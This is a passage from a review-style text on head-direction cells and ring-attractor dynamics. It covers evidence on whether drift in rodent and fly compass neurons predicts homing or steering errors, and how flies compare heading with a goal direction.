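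In slow-wave sleep, the activity formed a cone instead of a ring. The angle around the cone still matched the direction decoded from waking tuning curves, but total firing also varied, and near the tip the cells were almost silent and signalled no clear direction. The finding that the thalamic cells carry only one circular variable therefore applies only to waking and REM sleep, and even there, noise in the recordings could hide other variables.

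### Watching the bump move to a new landmark

In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) recorded many more cells and tested the ring while landmarks were changing. They gave mice a protein that glows when a neuron fires and filmed the anterodorsal thalamus through a miniature microscope on the head. Only 3 of 12 mice had enough cells to use, but in those three they recorded up to 255 cells at once, over 102 sessions of 20 minutes. A decoder trained on the opening minutes of each session estimated the mouse's heading with a median error of 5.96°.

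The researchers used measured directions to train both the decoder and the neural network that drew the cells' activity as a ring, so they did not search for the ring without using heading. The way the activity moved is stronger evidence.

Each mouse stood on a platform 20 cm across, inside a circular screen that showed one vertical white stripe. The stripe disappeared for two minutes and came back 90° from its old place. Ajabi and colleagues saw the bump slide to its new position through all the intermediate angles. They did not see the old bump fade as a new one grew at the new angle, or some cells switch before others, as might have happened if each cell had followed the stripe separately.

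Some of these resets took only seconds and others more than half a minute. Total activity, or network gain, fell further during the fast ones. A ring attractor model that included gain classified resets as fast or slow with 71% accuracy. Gain also fell when the stripe disappeared, and fell more when the bump had further to travel. Ajabi and colleagues suggest that gain may reflect uncertainty about heading. Knight's thesis, by contrast, had reported that a cue's reliability affected the cells' directions but not their firing rates.

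When the mouse had seen the stripe in its new position for only 20 seconds, the bump drifted back toward its original alignment as soon as the screen went dark. It drifted back much less after two minutes, which fits a learning rule that gradually links the ring to new views.

In another experiment, the stripe circled the mouse for seven minutes at 1.5° or 3° per second, and the bump followed it. When the stripe disappeared, the bump kept rotating relative to the room in the same direction and at a similar speed, then began to settle as it neared its original alignment. The researchers' model reproduces this if vision recalibrates the response to vestibular input.

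### Cells that do not keep their offsets

The prediction of fixed offsets fails for some cells in the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum. Kornienko, Latuske and colleagues (2018), in *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region*, recorded 93 head-direction cells there in nine mice. The mice explored a square platform while two light patterns on adjacent walls alternated every two minutes. A paper card on a third wall stayed in place.

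The researchers sorted the cells by whether they fired in time with the theta rhythm, a wave of brain activity at 6 to 10 cycles per second. The 34 non-rhythmic cells responded more strongly to the change of lights than the 59 rhythmic ones. Some non-rhythmic cells changed their preferred direction, and a few almost stopped firing under one of the patterns.

Kornienko and colleagues recorded 37 pairs of head-direction cells simultaneously. If both cells in a pair belong to one ring, the angle between their preferred directions should be the same under both patterns. Across all pairs, the angles under the two patterns correlated only moderately (0.65). The correlation between two sets of trials with the same pattern was 0.99, so unstable recordings can't explain the difference. The angles changed significantly in the 9 non-rhythmic pairs but not in the 20 rhythmic pairs.

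Nine pairs is a small sample, but the result rules out a single ring that governs every directional cell in the brain. It is weaker evidence against a ring in the thalamus. The non-rhythmic cells might combine a signal from that ring with information about particular landmarks, so their offsets could change while those within the ring stayed fixed.

It would be circular to count a cell as part of the ring only when it kept its offsets, because no recording could then contradict the model. Kornienko and colleagues avoided this by dividing the cells according to their rhythm, which does not depend on whether they turn together.

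### The same ring with different labels

A researcher given Fiete's data without any record of the mouse's behaviour could still find the ring and assign an angle to each position on it. The table gives three ways to label four of those positions.

| Position of the bump | First labelling | Rotated by 90° | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| B | 60° | 150° | 300° |
| C | 180° | 270° | 180° |
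| D | 270° | 0° | 90° |

A and B are 60° apart in all three columns, and B and C are 120° apart. In general, replacing α with α + c or with −α leaves the angle between any two positions unchanged. The activity, the offsets between cells and the distances in the cloud of points would also be the same, so the ring's geometry can't be used to choose between the columns. But the columns assign different headings to the same positions. B represents 60° in the first column and a direction 90° further clockwise in the second, and every right turn in the first column is a left turn in the third.

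After decoding α, Fiete's group resolved this ambiguity by choosing the zero and the direction round the ring that best matched the measured head angle. Those two choices could not have made unrelated signals agree for 31 minutes, so the match is strong evidence that the ring follows heading. The ring alone could not have provided this evidence, which depends on the head tracker's measurements.

The same ambiguity exists in Skaggs's model. The connections among its head-direction cells are symmetric under rotation and reflection, so they don't determine which position on the ring represents north or which way round represents a right turn. That information comes from rotation cells, which link right turns to one direction round the ring, and visual cells, which tie particular positions to landmarks.

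Without those visual inputs, the zero can drift while the ring continues to work. *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction Calibrated With Landmark Free Learning* describes a simulated ring that received only the turns of a robot rotating on the spot. Its error averaged about 5° over the first full turn and reached 94.5° within three minutes, but the ring still held a stable bump. The spun rats whose cells recovered their tuning at random angles had much the same problem.

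Real rings may be less symmetrical than the model. In the dark, Ajabi's mice had higher network gain when the decoded direction pointed to where the stripe had been. A researcher who didn't know about the stripe could therefore find that position on the ring from the activity alone, but would not know what it corresponded to.

Without measuring heading, we can't even tell how many times the bump goes round the ring for each full turn of the head. Cells with two equal and opposite preferred directions, like some in the retrosplenial cortex, would also trace out a ring, but the bump would go round it twice per full head turn.

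A ring could also represent a direction other than heading. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* describes "internal direction" cells whose signal alternates between left and right, both in waking and in REM sleep. These cells could form a ring because the direction they signal is a circular variable, but their bump would not simply mark where the head is pointing.

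The question of what the bump of activity represents is hardest to avoid during sleep, when a mouse's head is nearly still but the bump keeps moving around the ring. The bump then has a definite position that the current head direction does not determine. It might represent an imagined heading, or it might be drifting without representing anything. The ring has the same geometry in either case, so the difference would have to lie in how the rest of the brain uses the signal.

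## Whether the cells' errors predict a rat's homing errors

During sleep, the bump moves around the ring with no visible effect on what the mouse does. It might also have no effect on behavior when the animal is awake. Head-direction cells could follow heading closely while the rat finds its way by other means. Van der Meer (2007) raised this doubt in the title of a doctoral thesis, *Neural compass or epiphenomenon?* An epiphenomenon is a by-product that has no effects of its own.

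The alternative is what van der Meer calls the neural compass hypothesis. If a rat has stored the direction of a goal relative to the cells' reference direction, it can use the cells to head for the goal without any external cue. When a task requires a sense of heading, damage to the system should ruin performance, and the state of the cells should predict where the rat goes. The hypothesis is about what rats can do, so a rat that doesn't use the cells doesn't refute it. Unfavourable results are therefore easy to explain away unless the experimenter has an independent reason to think that the task requires a sense of heading.

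Van der Meer also distinguishes drift from a change of reference direction, although the two look alike in a recording of one cell. A rat whose cells have turned with a card may still know where everything is. Drift causes what aviation researchers call Type I disorientation, in which a pilot is wrong about their orientation and doesn't know it. If the cells guide navigation, a rat whose cells have drifted should set off in a direction that is wrong by the amount of the drift.

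### Choices in mazes

The early studies compared the cells' preferred directions with rats' choices among a few fixed alternatives. Dudchenko and Taube (1997) trained rats to find food on the arm of a radial maze that lay at a fixed angle from a white curtain. When the experimenters moved the curtain by 90° or 180°, the cells' preferred directions usually turned with it, and the rats usually chose the arm at the same angle from its new position. In the rare cases where the cells did not turn, the rats chose wrongly. On a few other trials, the rat chose wrongly even though the cells had their usual alignment.

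This is what a compass would produce, but van der Meer points out that the curtain could have controlled the cells and the rat's choices separately. An earlier result has the same weakness. Mizumori and Williams (1993) found that in the dark, cells in the laterodorsal thalamus became unstable and rats made more mistakes, but darkness could have caused the two effects separately.

*On the behavioral significance of head direction cells* (Golob et al., 2001) reports a clear mismatch between rats' head-direction cells and their choices. The rats were trained to find water in one corner of a square box with a card on the wall, then moved to a rectangular box with the same card. Taube reports in *Learning & Memory in the Head Direction Cell Circuit* that they chose the correct corner 77% of the time in the square and 78% in the rectangle, even though the cells' preferred directions shifted by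 more than 72° in 12 of the 13 sessions in the rectangle. If the rats had relied on these cells to find the corner, they should often have gone to the wrong one.

Van der Meer suggests two ways to reconcile this with a neural compass. The rats may not have needed a sense of heading for the task, or the cells may have switched to a new reference direction in the rectangle, so that their shift was not an error. The second explanation is less convincing, because a rat with a new reference direction would have to relearn the direction of the corner, and these rats did well without doing so. In one of Taube's examples, a rat chose the correct corner on two consecutive trials in the rectangle, although the cell's preferred direction differed between them. The rats more probably recognised the corner by its position relative to the card and the walls.

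Muir and Taube (2004) found the opposite mismatch. They led rats along a single roundabout route to water, then opened several other routes, including one that led straight there. The cells kept a stable direction, tied to the start of the maze, while the rats' choices varied from trial to trial. This is weaker evidence against a compass than Golob's result. Yoder and Taube observe that a compass should stay constant within a place while the animal's route changes according to where it expects a reward. Even an accurate compass wouldn't lead a rat to the water if the rat didn't know which direction the water was in, and Muir's rats may never have learned that.

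In a later experiment, Weiss and colleagues (2017) disoriented rats and let them search for a reward in a rectangular enclosure. According to Dudchenko and colleagues, the cells' preferred directions stayed stable over blocks of trials while the rats chose different corners, so the cells did not predict individual choices. But the longer the preferred directions had stayed the same, the more accurate the rats became.

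None of these tasks is a good test, because the rat can see a landmark. If the cells and the rat's choices agree, the landmark may have caused both. If they disagree, the rat may have used the landmark instead of the cells' signal. Tasks without landmarks avoid both problems.

### Homing on a cleaned table

Rats prefer to eat in shelter, so a rat that finds a large piece of food in the open will carry it home. Van der Meer used this habit on a white circular table 185 cm across, surrounded by curtains. A rat left a box at the edge to fetch a piece of cheese puff from the centre, where a tube rose around the rat and held it for a minute. During that minute, the experimenter wiped the table, replaced the box with a clean one, and added three identical boxes at 90° intervals. On some trials, a motor also turned the tube and the rat by 90°, at 1.5° per second, a speed meant to be too slow for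 the vestibular organs to detect.

A rat relying on smells or sounds in the room would still return to the correct box, whereas a rat relying on its own sense of direction would go to the box 90° away. Mittelstaedt and Mittelstaedt (1980) had used the same method on desert mice retrieving their pups. When the experimenters turned the mice very slowly, the mice missed the nest by the angle of the turn.

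Van der Meer recorded cells in three rats during this task, over 11 sessions. The table lists some of the sessions, with anticlockwise angles positive. The last column gives the direction in which the rat returned, relative to its original box.

| Turn of the tube | Shift in the cells' preferred directions | Rat's return |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 83° and 86° | 78° |
| −90° | −28° to −82° (three cells) | −122° |
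| None | 53° and 63° | 48° |
| None | 36° and 88° | 42° |
| None | −32° and −3° | −19° |
| None | roughly 50° (two cells) | −50° |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. Nobody had turned these rats, but their cells' preferred directions drifted by tens of degrees while they waited, and the rats then went to the wrong place, in the direction of the drift. In the last row, the prediction plainly failed.

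In another session, two cells shifted by −106° and −122° while the rat returned at 110°. But both cells seemed to change direction just before the tube went up, and their shifts measured from that moment were 150° and 156°. Choosing a new baseline after seeing a mismatch is risky, so van der Meer reported the overall correlation between shift and return in three ways: 0.30 with the original figures, 0.46 without the session and 0.50 with the new baseline. Without that session, shift and return differed by 43° on average, compared with the 90° expected if they were unrelated.

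The evidence is weaker than these statistics suggest. The 19 data points came from at most 11 sessions, and the preferred directions of cells recorded together tend to rotate together, so many of the points are near-duplicates. Some of the cells also had weak tuning. *Evidence for the use of an internal sense of direction in homing* (van der Meer, Richmond and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the work, emphasizes the rat's internal sense of direction, as the thesis does.

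### Blindfolded rats

Valerio and Taube (2012) provided stronger evidence. Their rats wore blindfolds, and during each session their home was a refuge at the edge of a large circular arena. The experimenters first recorded a cell in the anterodorsal thalamus for six minutes while the rat was in the refuge, to establish the cell's preferred direction. The rat then went out, searched until it found a food pellet, and carried the pellet back. On each trip, Valerio and Taube measured how far the cell's preferred direction had shifted by the time the rat found the pellet, and how far the rat's homeward heading deviated from the direction of the refuge.

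The compass hypothesis predicts the size and the sign of the error. Suppose the preferred directions have shifted by δ since the rat was in the refuge. When the head points in direction h, the cells now fire as they used to fire at h − δ. If the refuge lies in direction b, the rat will turn until the cells signal b, at which point

h − δ = b, so h = b + δ

and the rat sets off with an error of δ. A cell that preferred 90° in the refuge and 60° during the search should therefore go with a homeward path that is off by −30°.

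Across trials, the correlation between shift and error was 0.72, so the shift accounts for about half of the variation in the errors. On three trials that Taube shows, the shifts were −8.6°, 18.0° and −36.8°, and the errors were −7.5°, 8.5° and −42.2°, respectively. The shift was already present when the rat picked up the pellet, so the mistaken journey home can't have caused it. In The Dartmouth's *Study analyzes brain's navigation capabilities* (2012), Taube said that the cells' firing predicted the error and its size as soon as the rat took its first step.

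A correlation does not test whether the two angles are equal. Errors that were always half the size of the shifts would give a perfect correlation of 1. Simple geometry suggests that the errors should sometimes be smaller than the shifts, depending on when the bump slips:

- If it slips while the rat is at the pellet, the rat has already worked out where the refuge is, and the homeward error should equal the whole slip.
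- If it slips steadily during a straight run outward, the rat's estimate of the refuge's direction is already off by half the slip. This partly cancels the later mistake, and the homeward error should be about half the slip.
- If it slips just as the rat leaves, the outward and homeward directions are wrong by the same angle. The mistakes cancel, and a rat that relies only on its own movements should get home.

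One of Taube's examples looks like cancellation, with a shift of −22.3° and a homeward error of only −2.0°. The rat could also have had another cue on that trip. To tell which, an experimenter would have to follow the drift moment by moment along the outward path, which is difficult with one cell because it does not fire at most headings.

### Correcting the error

Valerio and Taube looked at what the cells did when a rat that had missed its refuge eventually found it. Sometimes a cell's preferred direction returned to its old value, which they call resetting. In one example, a cell preferred 102° in the refuge at the start and 108° after the first trip. It drifted to 80° on the second trip and returned to 105° when the rat was back inside.

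On other trials, the cell remapped, meaning that it kept its new preferred direction. One cell that remapped initially preferred 196° in the refuge. On the first trip, its preferred direction shifted by −63.8° and the rat's homing error was −43.7°. Back in the refuge, the cell preferred 125°, and on later visits its preferred direction stayed between 113° and 136°. Resetting was more common after small homing errors, and remapping after large ones.

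Remapping helps to show what standard makes the cells right or wrong, which the rotating cards left open. The alignment that mattered was the one the cells had when the rat last left home. Relative to its original alignment, this cell was wrong by about 70° on every trip after the first, yet on the second trip the rat missed the refuge by only 14.5°. On this view, the cells' zero direction is arbitrary at the start of a trip, but any drift after the rat sets out is an error, because the rat's route home depends on the zero staying fixed.

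This standard comes from the rat's need to return to its refuge, and it gives a reason to describe the drifting cells as misrepresenting heading. The rat behaves as it would if its head pointed where the cells indicate, which a purely correlational account leaves out. Its route would have been correct if the signal had been correct.

### Matched errors and lesions

A lesion can't provide this kind of evidence. Frohardt and colleagues (2006) destroyed either the anterodorsal thalamus or the dorsal tegmental nucleus and tested rats on a similar homing task. Both groups became less accurate, especially the rats with tegmental lesions. But the rats were almost as impaired when they could see as when they wore blindfolds, and van der Meer notes that the experiment included no version of the task on which they matched healthy rats. The lesions might have damaged their sense of heading, their memory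 for the refuge or something more general. The tegmental result is especially hard to interpret because only about one in eight neurons there is a head-direction cell, while roughly three-quarters signal the speed of head movements.

A lesion study tests only whether the rats do worse, and almost any damage could make them worse. Using a recording to predict an error of −40° on one trip and +10° on the next is a stricter test, because the prediction could easily be wrong. Poor memory or low motivation would explain why a rat misses its refuge, but not why it misses to the left when the cells have shifted to the left.

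The same reasoning could help with the spun rats. Grieves and colleagues could not determine whether the bump had dissolved or was intact but in the wrong place. If it had dissolved, rats heading home after such a spin should scatter in all directions, regardless of what the cells had been doing. If it was intact, each rat should miss by the angle the bump had slipped.

### Silencing an input to the compass

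Even if the cells' errors match the rat's homing errors, both could have the same cause. If the inner ear underestimates a turn by 30°, the head-direction cells will be wrong by 30°, but so will any other part of the brain that adds up the same signals, and that part might be guiding the rat instead. This objection is strongest for van der Meer's slow rotations, because a turn that the inner ear can't detect will cause errors in every system that depends on it. The objection is weaker for the drift in rats that nobody turned. If some of that drift comes from noise within the ring, a separate system would have its own noise, and its errors would not match the cells' errors.

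Butler and colleagues (2017) therefore disturbed the signal deliberately. They used optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that researchers can switch them on or off with light. They targeted the nucleus prepositus, a brainstem area that supplies the head-direction circuit with information about head turns. When they inhibited this pathway in the dark, head-direction cells lost their stable preferred directions, while the animals moved about as usual. In a homing task under the same inhibition, the animals made directional errors whose size and direction were within the range expected from the cells' instability.

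This shows that the disturbance caused the homing errors, and since the rats moved normally, clumsiness can't explain them. But Dudchenko and colleagues call the link to the cells indirect, because Butler's team measured the cells' drift in separate sessions from the homing test. They could compare the spread of drifts with the spread of errors, but could not check whether a drift to the left went with an error to the left on the same trip. Valerio and Taube did match drifts with errors trip by trip, but without an intervention.

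The intervention also only partly answers the shared-cause objection. The nucleus prepositus is upstream of the head-direction cells, and Dillingham and Vann describe its links with other areas that handle head movement. Inhibiting it could therefore also disturb a second, unrecorded measure of direction. The most direct remedy is to move the bump itself without changing the self-motion signals, as researchers have done in flies.

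Newer work in rodents has found a match between cells' errors and homing errors within single trips, but in grid cells rather than head-direction cells. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2025, *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reported recordings from mice that searched for a lever in the dark and then went home. The lattice's orientation drifted within a trial, and the drift correlated with the direction in which the mouse headed home. When the mouse reached the lever, the cells began to measure distance from it, but the lattice's orientation did not reset. Grid cells depend on the head-direction system, so this is what one would expect if drift in that system had shifted both the lattice and the mouse's homing direction. But grid cells also signal position, so the result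 does not show that head-direction cells guided the mouse.

### Rats that manage without the signal

Rats can solve some navigation tasks without a working head-direction signal. Most head-direction cells lose their tuning when a rat is upside down. In *The head-direction signal is critical for navigation requiring a cognitive map*, Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) recorded the cells while inverted rats looked for an escape hole. Although the cells had no directional tuning, the rats found the hole when they started from either of two familiar points. They failed when they started from a new one.

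Gibson and colleagues conclude that rats can follow a learned habit without the head-direction signal but need it to work out a new route. From a familiar start, a rat can move toward a particular sight, as it learned to do in training. The inverted rats' success from familiar starts is good evidence that rats don't always need the cells. Their failure from a new start is weaker evidence that rats need the cells to work out a route. Like a lesion deficit, it shows that the rats lacked something they needed, but being upside down may disturb more than the head-direction signal. The untuned cells also did not predict which way the rats would go wrong.

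Lesion studies extend the list of tasks that rats can do without a normal head-direction signal. Dillingham and Vann review experiments on rats without a lateral mammillary nucleus, which should have little or no directional firing in the thalamus or the cortex. These rats alternate normally between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. They also do well on a maze with eight arms only 45° apart, even when the experimenters remove visual cues or make cues within the maze unreliable. In a pool with a hidden platform, they are slow at first to learn each new platform location, then catch up. The rats are also slow to adjust when the experimenters move a familiar platform to the opposite side. On this evidence, the signal matters most when a rat has to learn something quickly.

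The result from the eight-armed maze is the most troublesome of these. The arms are close enough together that a rat without a sense of heading should confuse them, at least without other cues. Perhaps the rats had cues that the experimenters missed, kept some source of direction after the lesion, or learned another strategy over weeks of practice.

Wilton and colleagues (2001) designed a task in which these alternatives don't help. They hid a platform in a pool at a fixed distance and compass direction from a cylinder, and moved the two together between trials. The cylinder looked the same from every side, so a rat could use it to judge how far away the platform was but not in which direction. Rats with lesions of the anterodorsal and laterodorsal thalamus did badly. Van der Meer notes that rats without a hippocampus can do this task, which suggests that it requires a sense of direction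 more than a map.

Homing without landmarks should be a similar case. Van der Meer found that lesions aimed at the lateral mammillary nucleus impaired rats on the cleaned table but not when a cue was visible. None of the lesions was complete, and Dillingham and Vann wrote in 2019 that no study had yet successfully tested selective lesions of this nucleus on food-carrying tasks. Rats with anterodorsal lesions tend to return to a place next to their refuge, which suggests that their sense of direction is coarser but not completely lost. Rats without a postsubiculum can still home without landmarks, but they may still be using head-direction cells in the thalamus, which stay directional when the postsubiculum is gone.

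Reviewers disagree more about how to explain these results than about the results themselves. Weiss and Derdikman (2018), in *Role of the head-direction signal in spatial tasks*, suggest that the signal's influence on behaviour depends on whether it is properly aligned. This would be consistent with the findings that some rats became more accurate as their cells settled and others got lost when theirs drifted.

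Dudchenko and colleagues note that the cells predict behaviour better in homing tasks than in choices between corners or arms. They suggest that the brain has at least two kinds of directional cell. The classic cells, which depend on the vestibular organs, would guide a rat that can rely only on its own movements. Cells tied to landmarks, like those with two preferred directions in the retrosplenial cortex, would guide it toward a corner next to a card. This would also explain why Golob's rats chose correctly while their thalamic cells signalled a different direction. But Golob's team recorded only the classic cells, and a rat that simply recognises a corner needs no directional cell. A better test would be to record both kinds during the corner task and see whether the landmark cells predict the rat's mistakes as well as its correct choices.

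## Watching and moving the heading signal in flies

The ideal test of whether an animal steers by its heading signal would be to move the bump and measure which way the animal turns. Researchers have come close to this in fruit flies, because a microscope can show a fly's whole bump at once.

The fly's compass cells are the E-PG neurons. Their dendrites, the branches that receive input, extend into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. Each cell's dendrites occupy one wedge of it, and cells with neighbouring preferred directions occupy neighbouring wedges, so the ring that researchers had to reconstruct from mouse recordings is visible in the fly's anatomy.

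Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, filmed these cells with a glowing protein, as Ajabi and colleagues later did in mice. They fixed a fly's head under the microscope and put its feet on a 6 mm-wide foam ball floating on air. A curved screen covering 270° showed a bright vertical stripe. When the fly tried to turn, it turned the ball instead, and a computer moved the stripe as if the fly had turned.

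All 15 flies had a bump of activity about 82° wide, which moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. The bump's position matched the fly's virtual heading, apart from an offset that differed between flies. With the stripe straight ahead, the bump could be at the top of the ellipsoid body in one fly and at the bottom in another. The offset sometimes changed between trials but rarely within a trial.

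These flies never turned relative to the room, so the earth's magnetic field stayed at a constant angle to their heads. A magnetic compass would have given a constant reading while the bump kept rotating.

### Scenes, shifts and darkness

To test whether a bump that follows a stripe simply marks where the stripe falls on the eye, Seelig and Jayaraman showed nine flies a scene with several vertical and horizontal stripes. A map of visual features should have produced wider and more complicated activity, but there was still a single bump of about the same width. With two identical stripes, the bump usually stayed with one of them, even when the other was in front of the fly. Occasionally it switched to the alignment that fitted the other stripe.

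The researchers made the stripe jump by 60° or 120° to separate its effect on the bump from that of the fly's own turns. Across 50 jumps in six flies, the bump generally returned to its old offset from the stripe, at varying speeds. They also changed the gain, which is the ratio of the stripe's movement to the ball's. At a gain of 0.6, turning the ball by 100° moved the stripe by 60°. The bump nearly always followed the stripe, which is evidence against it only adding up the fly's turns, though at low gain it sometimes followed the fly's movements more closely.

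In complete darkness, the bump followed the ball's turning in 11 flies, but errors accumulated and it missed very small or slow turns. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump often faded, then reappeared in the expected place when the fly moved again. Over 499 pauses averaging 6.7 seconds, the bump's position changed by about 1° on average, but with a standard deviation of about 44°. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes the recurrent circuit that moves the bump in the dark, in which a separate group of neurons signals the speed of turning.

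The glow changes too slowly to show whether the bump represents the fly's present heading or, as in the rat's thalamus, the heading it will have a moment later.

In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026), flies tracked the edge of an odour plume. The bump stayed aligned with heading, with the wind serving as a landmark, and its height and width were similar whether or not the fly could smell the odour. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, this is evidence that the bump is invariant to odour, which makes its correlation with heading more specific.

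Larval zebrafish have a similar circuit in the hindbrain. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023) imaged 31 fish with their heads held still and their tails free. They found a bump of activity that rotated when the fish made swimming movements to the left or right and otherwise stayed still. The bump tracked these movements equally well without visual feedback. Vestibular signals can't have driven it either, since the fish could not turn, so it was probably driven by copies of the commands to the tail muscles.

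### Creating a bump with light

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) manipulated the bump as well as observing it. They used optogenetics to make the E-PG cells respond to light, then aimed a laser at one of eight places on the ellipsoid body for about a second. The flies were tethered and beating their wings, and a virtual scene turned according to the difference between the left and right wingbeats.

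As the light created a new bump, the old one faded away. When the light went off, the new bump shrank to a natural height and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. The light did not have this effect in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

The artificial bump persisted after the laser stopped, which also helps to show that the E-PG cells are part of the circuit that maintains the heading signal. If they only copied a bump from elsewhere, the original bump should have returned immediately.

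Kim and colleagues next lit two places at once, keeping the power constant at one and raising it at the other. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, as expected if the cells inhibit one another. In the dark, the surviving bump drifted gradually through neighbouring wedges, as it should in a ring attractor. In a network where the strongest group simply wins, the bump should instead vanish and reappear at random distant positions.

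The connections seem to be mainly short-range excitation with inhibition all round the ring. If excitation reached further, it should take more laser power to make the bump jump 180° than 90°, but the researchers found no significant difference. When they moved a visual bar by 60° to 150° in ten flies, the bump tended to slide after small moves and jump after large ones. A model with short-range excitation reproduced this mix of slides and jumps more easily, but the longer-range model could also reproduce it under other assumptions about the visual input, so the laser results are better evidence about the connections.

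It is unclear how moving the bump affected behaviour. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues left the bar on and shifted the bump for 2.5 seconds while the fly was steering steadily. Across 47 trials, the ten flies turned more than in 98 control periods. Their turns also varied more when the bump had moved further. But the researchers did not report that the flies consistently turned in the direction that would undo the shift. A fly startled by a sudden change in its compass might also turn more, in no particular direction.

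The task may be part of the reason, because a fly can keep a bar in front of it by turning towards the side where it sees the bar, without knowing its heading. To test whether flies use the bump, researchers needed a task that requires the fly to know its heading.

### Flying by an artificial sun

One such task is to keep a bright spot at an arbitrary angle. Giraldo, Leitch and colleagues (2018), in *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila*, surrounded tethered flies with a screen that showed either a dark stripe or a bright spot, 2.4° wide, that represented the sun. Flies generally kept the stripe in front of them, but different flies kept the sun at different angles, such as to the left or behind.

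The flies also tended to return to the same angle on their next flight. After a five-minute break, a fly's two headings differed by 49.8° on average, compared with 76.3° for randomly paired first and second flights. The differences were still smaller than expected by chance after one and two hours. The evidence at six hours is weaker because it depends on excluding flights with an unsteady heading. Unlike bees, the flies did not adjust their angle for how far the real sun would have moved during the break.

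Giraldo and colleagues then silenced the E-PG cells by giving them a potassium channel that makes neurons less likely to fire. They used three genetic lines, which target slightly different sets of cells. The silenced flies could still keep the sun at a steady angle, but they tended to keep it in front of them. To test whether their headings were less varied than normal, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of 50 control flies and counted how often a sample was less varied than the silenced group.

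| Flies | Number in first sun flight | Share of control samples with less variety | Number in second sun flight | Share of control samples with less variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 111 | – | 108 | – |
| Line SS00096 | 54 | under 0.1% | 49 | under 0.1% |
| Line SS00408 | 64 | under 0.1% | 66 | under 0.1% |
| Line SS00131 | 60 | 9.8% | 60 | 1.1% |

The third line had the weakest effect, and the researchers suspect it produced less of the potassium channel. Blocking the cells' output in walking flies causes a similar shift towards facing the sun, according to *Temporal identity establishes columnar neuron morphology, connectivity, and function*.

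This result is more informative than most lesion results in rats. The silenced flies could still see the sun and steer, they were still motivated, and they kept the stripe in front of them about as well as the controls did. They lost only the ability to hold the sun at an arbitrary angle. But they might have lost their memory of the chosen angle rather than their sense of heading, because the circuit that stores the angle may need E-PG input. Silencing can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it doesn't show that a fly steers by the position of the bump.

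### Turning to undo a shift

If a fly steers by the position of the bump, moving the bump should make the fly turn by a predictable amount, just as drift should make a homing rat miss by a predictable angle. Suppose a fly is walking in its chosen direction, 0°, and an experimenter moves the bump to the position for a heading 60° clockwise. The fly should turn 60° anticlockwise to bring the bump back, which leaves it facing −60°.

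Flies on a ball may walk in one direction for metres at a time. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Vikram Vijayan, Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues in Gaby Maimon's laboratory reported an experiment testing whether the flies were aiming for an internal goal direction or going straight by chance. When the researchers rotated the bump, the flies turned in the direction that would bring it back. Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals* describes the turn as commensurate with the rotation of the compass.

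This is the best direct evidence for the use claim. The drift in Valerio and Taube's rats arose on its own, but the experimenters chose when to move the bump in Green's flies, so ordinary errors in sensing turns can't explain why the fly turned afterwards. A general disturbance would not explain which way it turned.

*Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) describes one way to move the bump of E-PG activity: giving PEN1 neurons a receptor for the chemical ATP and puffing ATP onto them. PEN1 neurons normally signal to the E-PG cells how fast the fly is turning, so the puff makes the compass register a turn that never happened. If the fly then turns, the cause might be a reflex, because an animal that senses an unwanted turn to the right may correct it by turning left even if it has no goal direction.

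The two explanations predict different behavior when the fly is already off course. If it is facing 60° left of its goal and the experimenter makes the compass register a 60° turn to the right, the bump will be at the goal. A fly that compares the bump with a goal should then go straight, whereas a fly with only the reflex should turn left.

### Comparing heading with a goal

When a fly walks straight towards its goal, its heading and goal direction are the same, so a recording made then can't show which of them the bump represents. Mussells Pires and colleagues separated the two in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024). According to Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"*, the E-PG bump rotated whenever the researchers rotated the virtual scene, but activity in another group of cells, FC2, stayed at the original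 direction. Using light to activate FC2 cells in one place made flies walk in a direction the experimenters had chosen.

Monarch butterflies also seem to have separate signals for heading and goal. In *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023) recorded from tethered butterflies keeping a course relative to a virtual sun. Some neurons changed their tuning when the butterfly's goal changed, but not when its heading changed after a disturbance to its compass.

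To steer, the brain has to convert these two directions into a command to turn left or right. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, studied three groups of cells that do this. Each group receives a copy of the heading signal, shifted by about 120° from the other two. The groups called PFL3L and PFL3R drive left and right turns.

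A simplified version shows why the shifts help. Let e be the angle by which the fly faces clockwise of its goal, and measure each group's activity relative to its average level:

- left drive = cos(e − 60°)
- right drive = cos(e + 60°)

When the fly faces its goal, e is zero and both drives are 0.5, so they cancel. When it faces 30° to the right of its goal, the left drive is about 0.87 and the right drive is 0, so the fly turns left. In general the left drive exceeds the right by about 1.73 sin e. The difference is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, but any small deviation from that heading makes the fly turn further away from it. The third group, PFL2, is most active when the fly faces far from its goal, and it strengthens the steering.

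This comparison explains why the arbitrary offset between the bump and the world does no harm. If the fly's heading is h, its goal is g and the offset is o, the bump is at h + o. A fly that stores its goal by the bump's position stores g + o, and the difference is still h − g. The offset matters only if it changes after the fly has stored the goal. A fly's compass can therefore be wrong even though its zero is arbitrary, for much the same reason as in the rats that lost their refuge. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) similarly defines a compass as a set of neurons that keep the same relation to directions in the surroundings over the times and distances that matter to the behaviour, but not necessarily from one bout of behaviour to the next.

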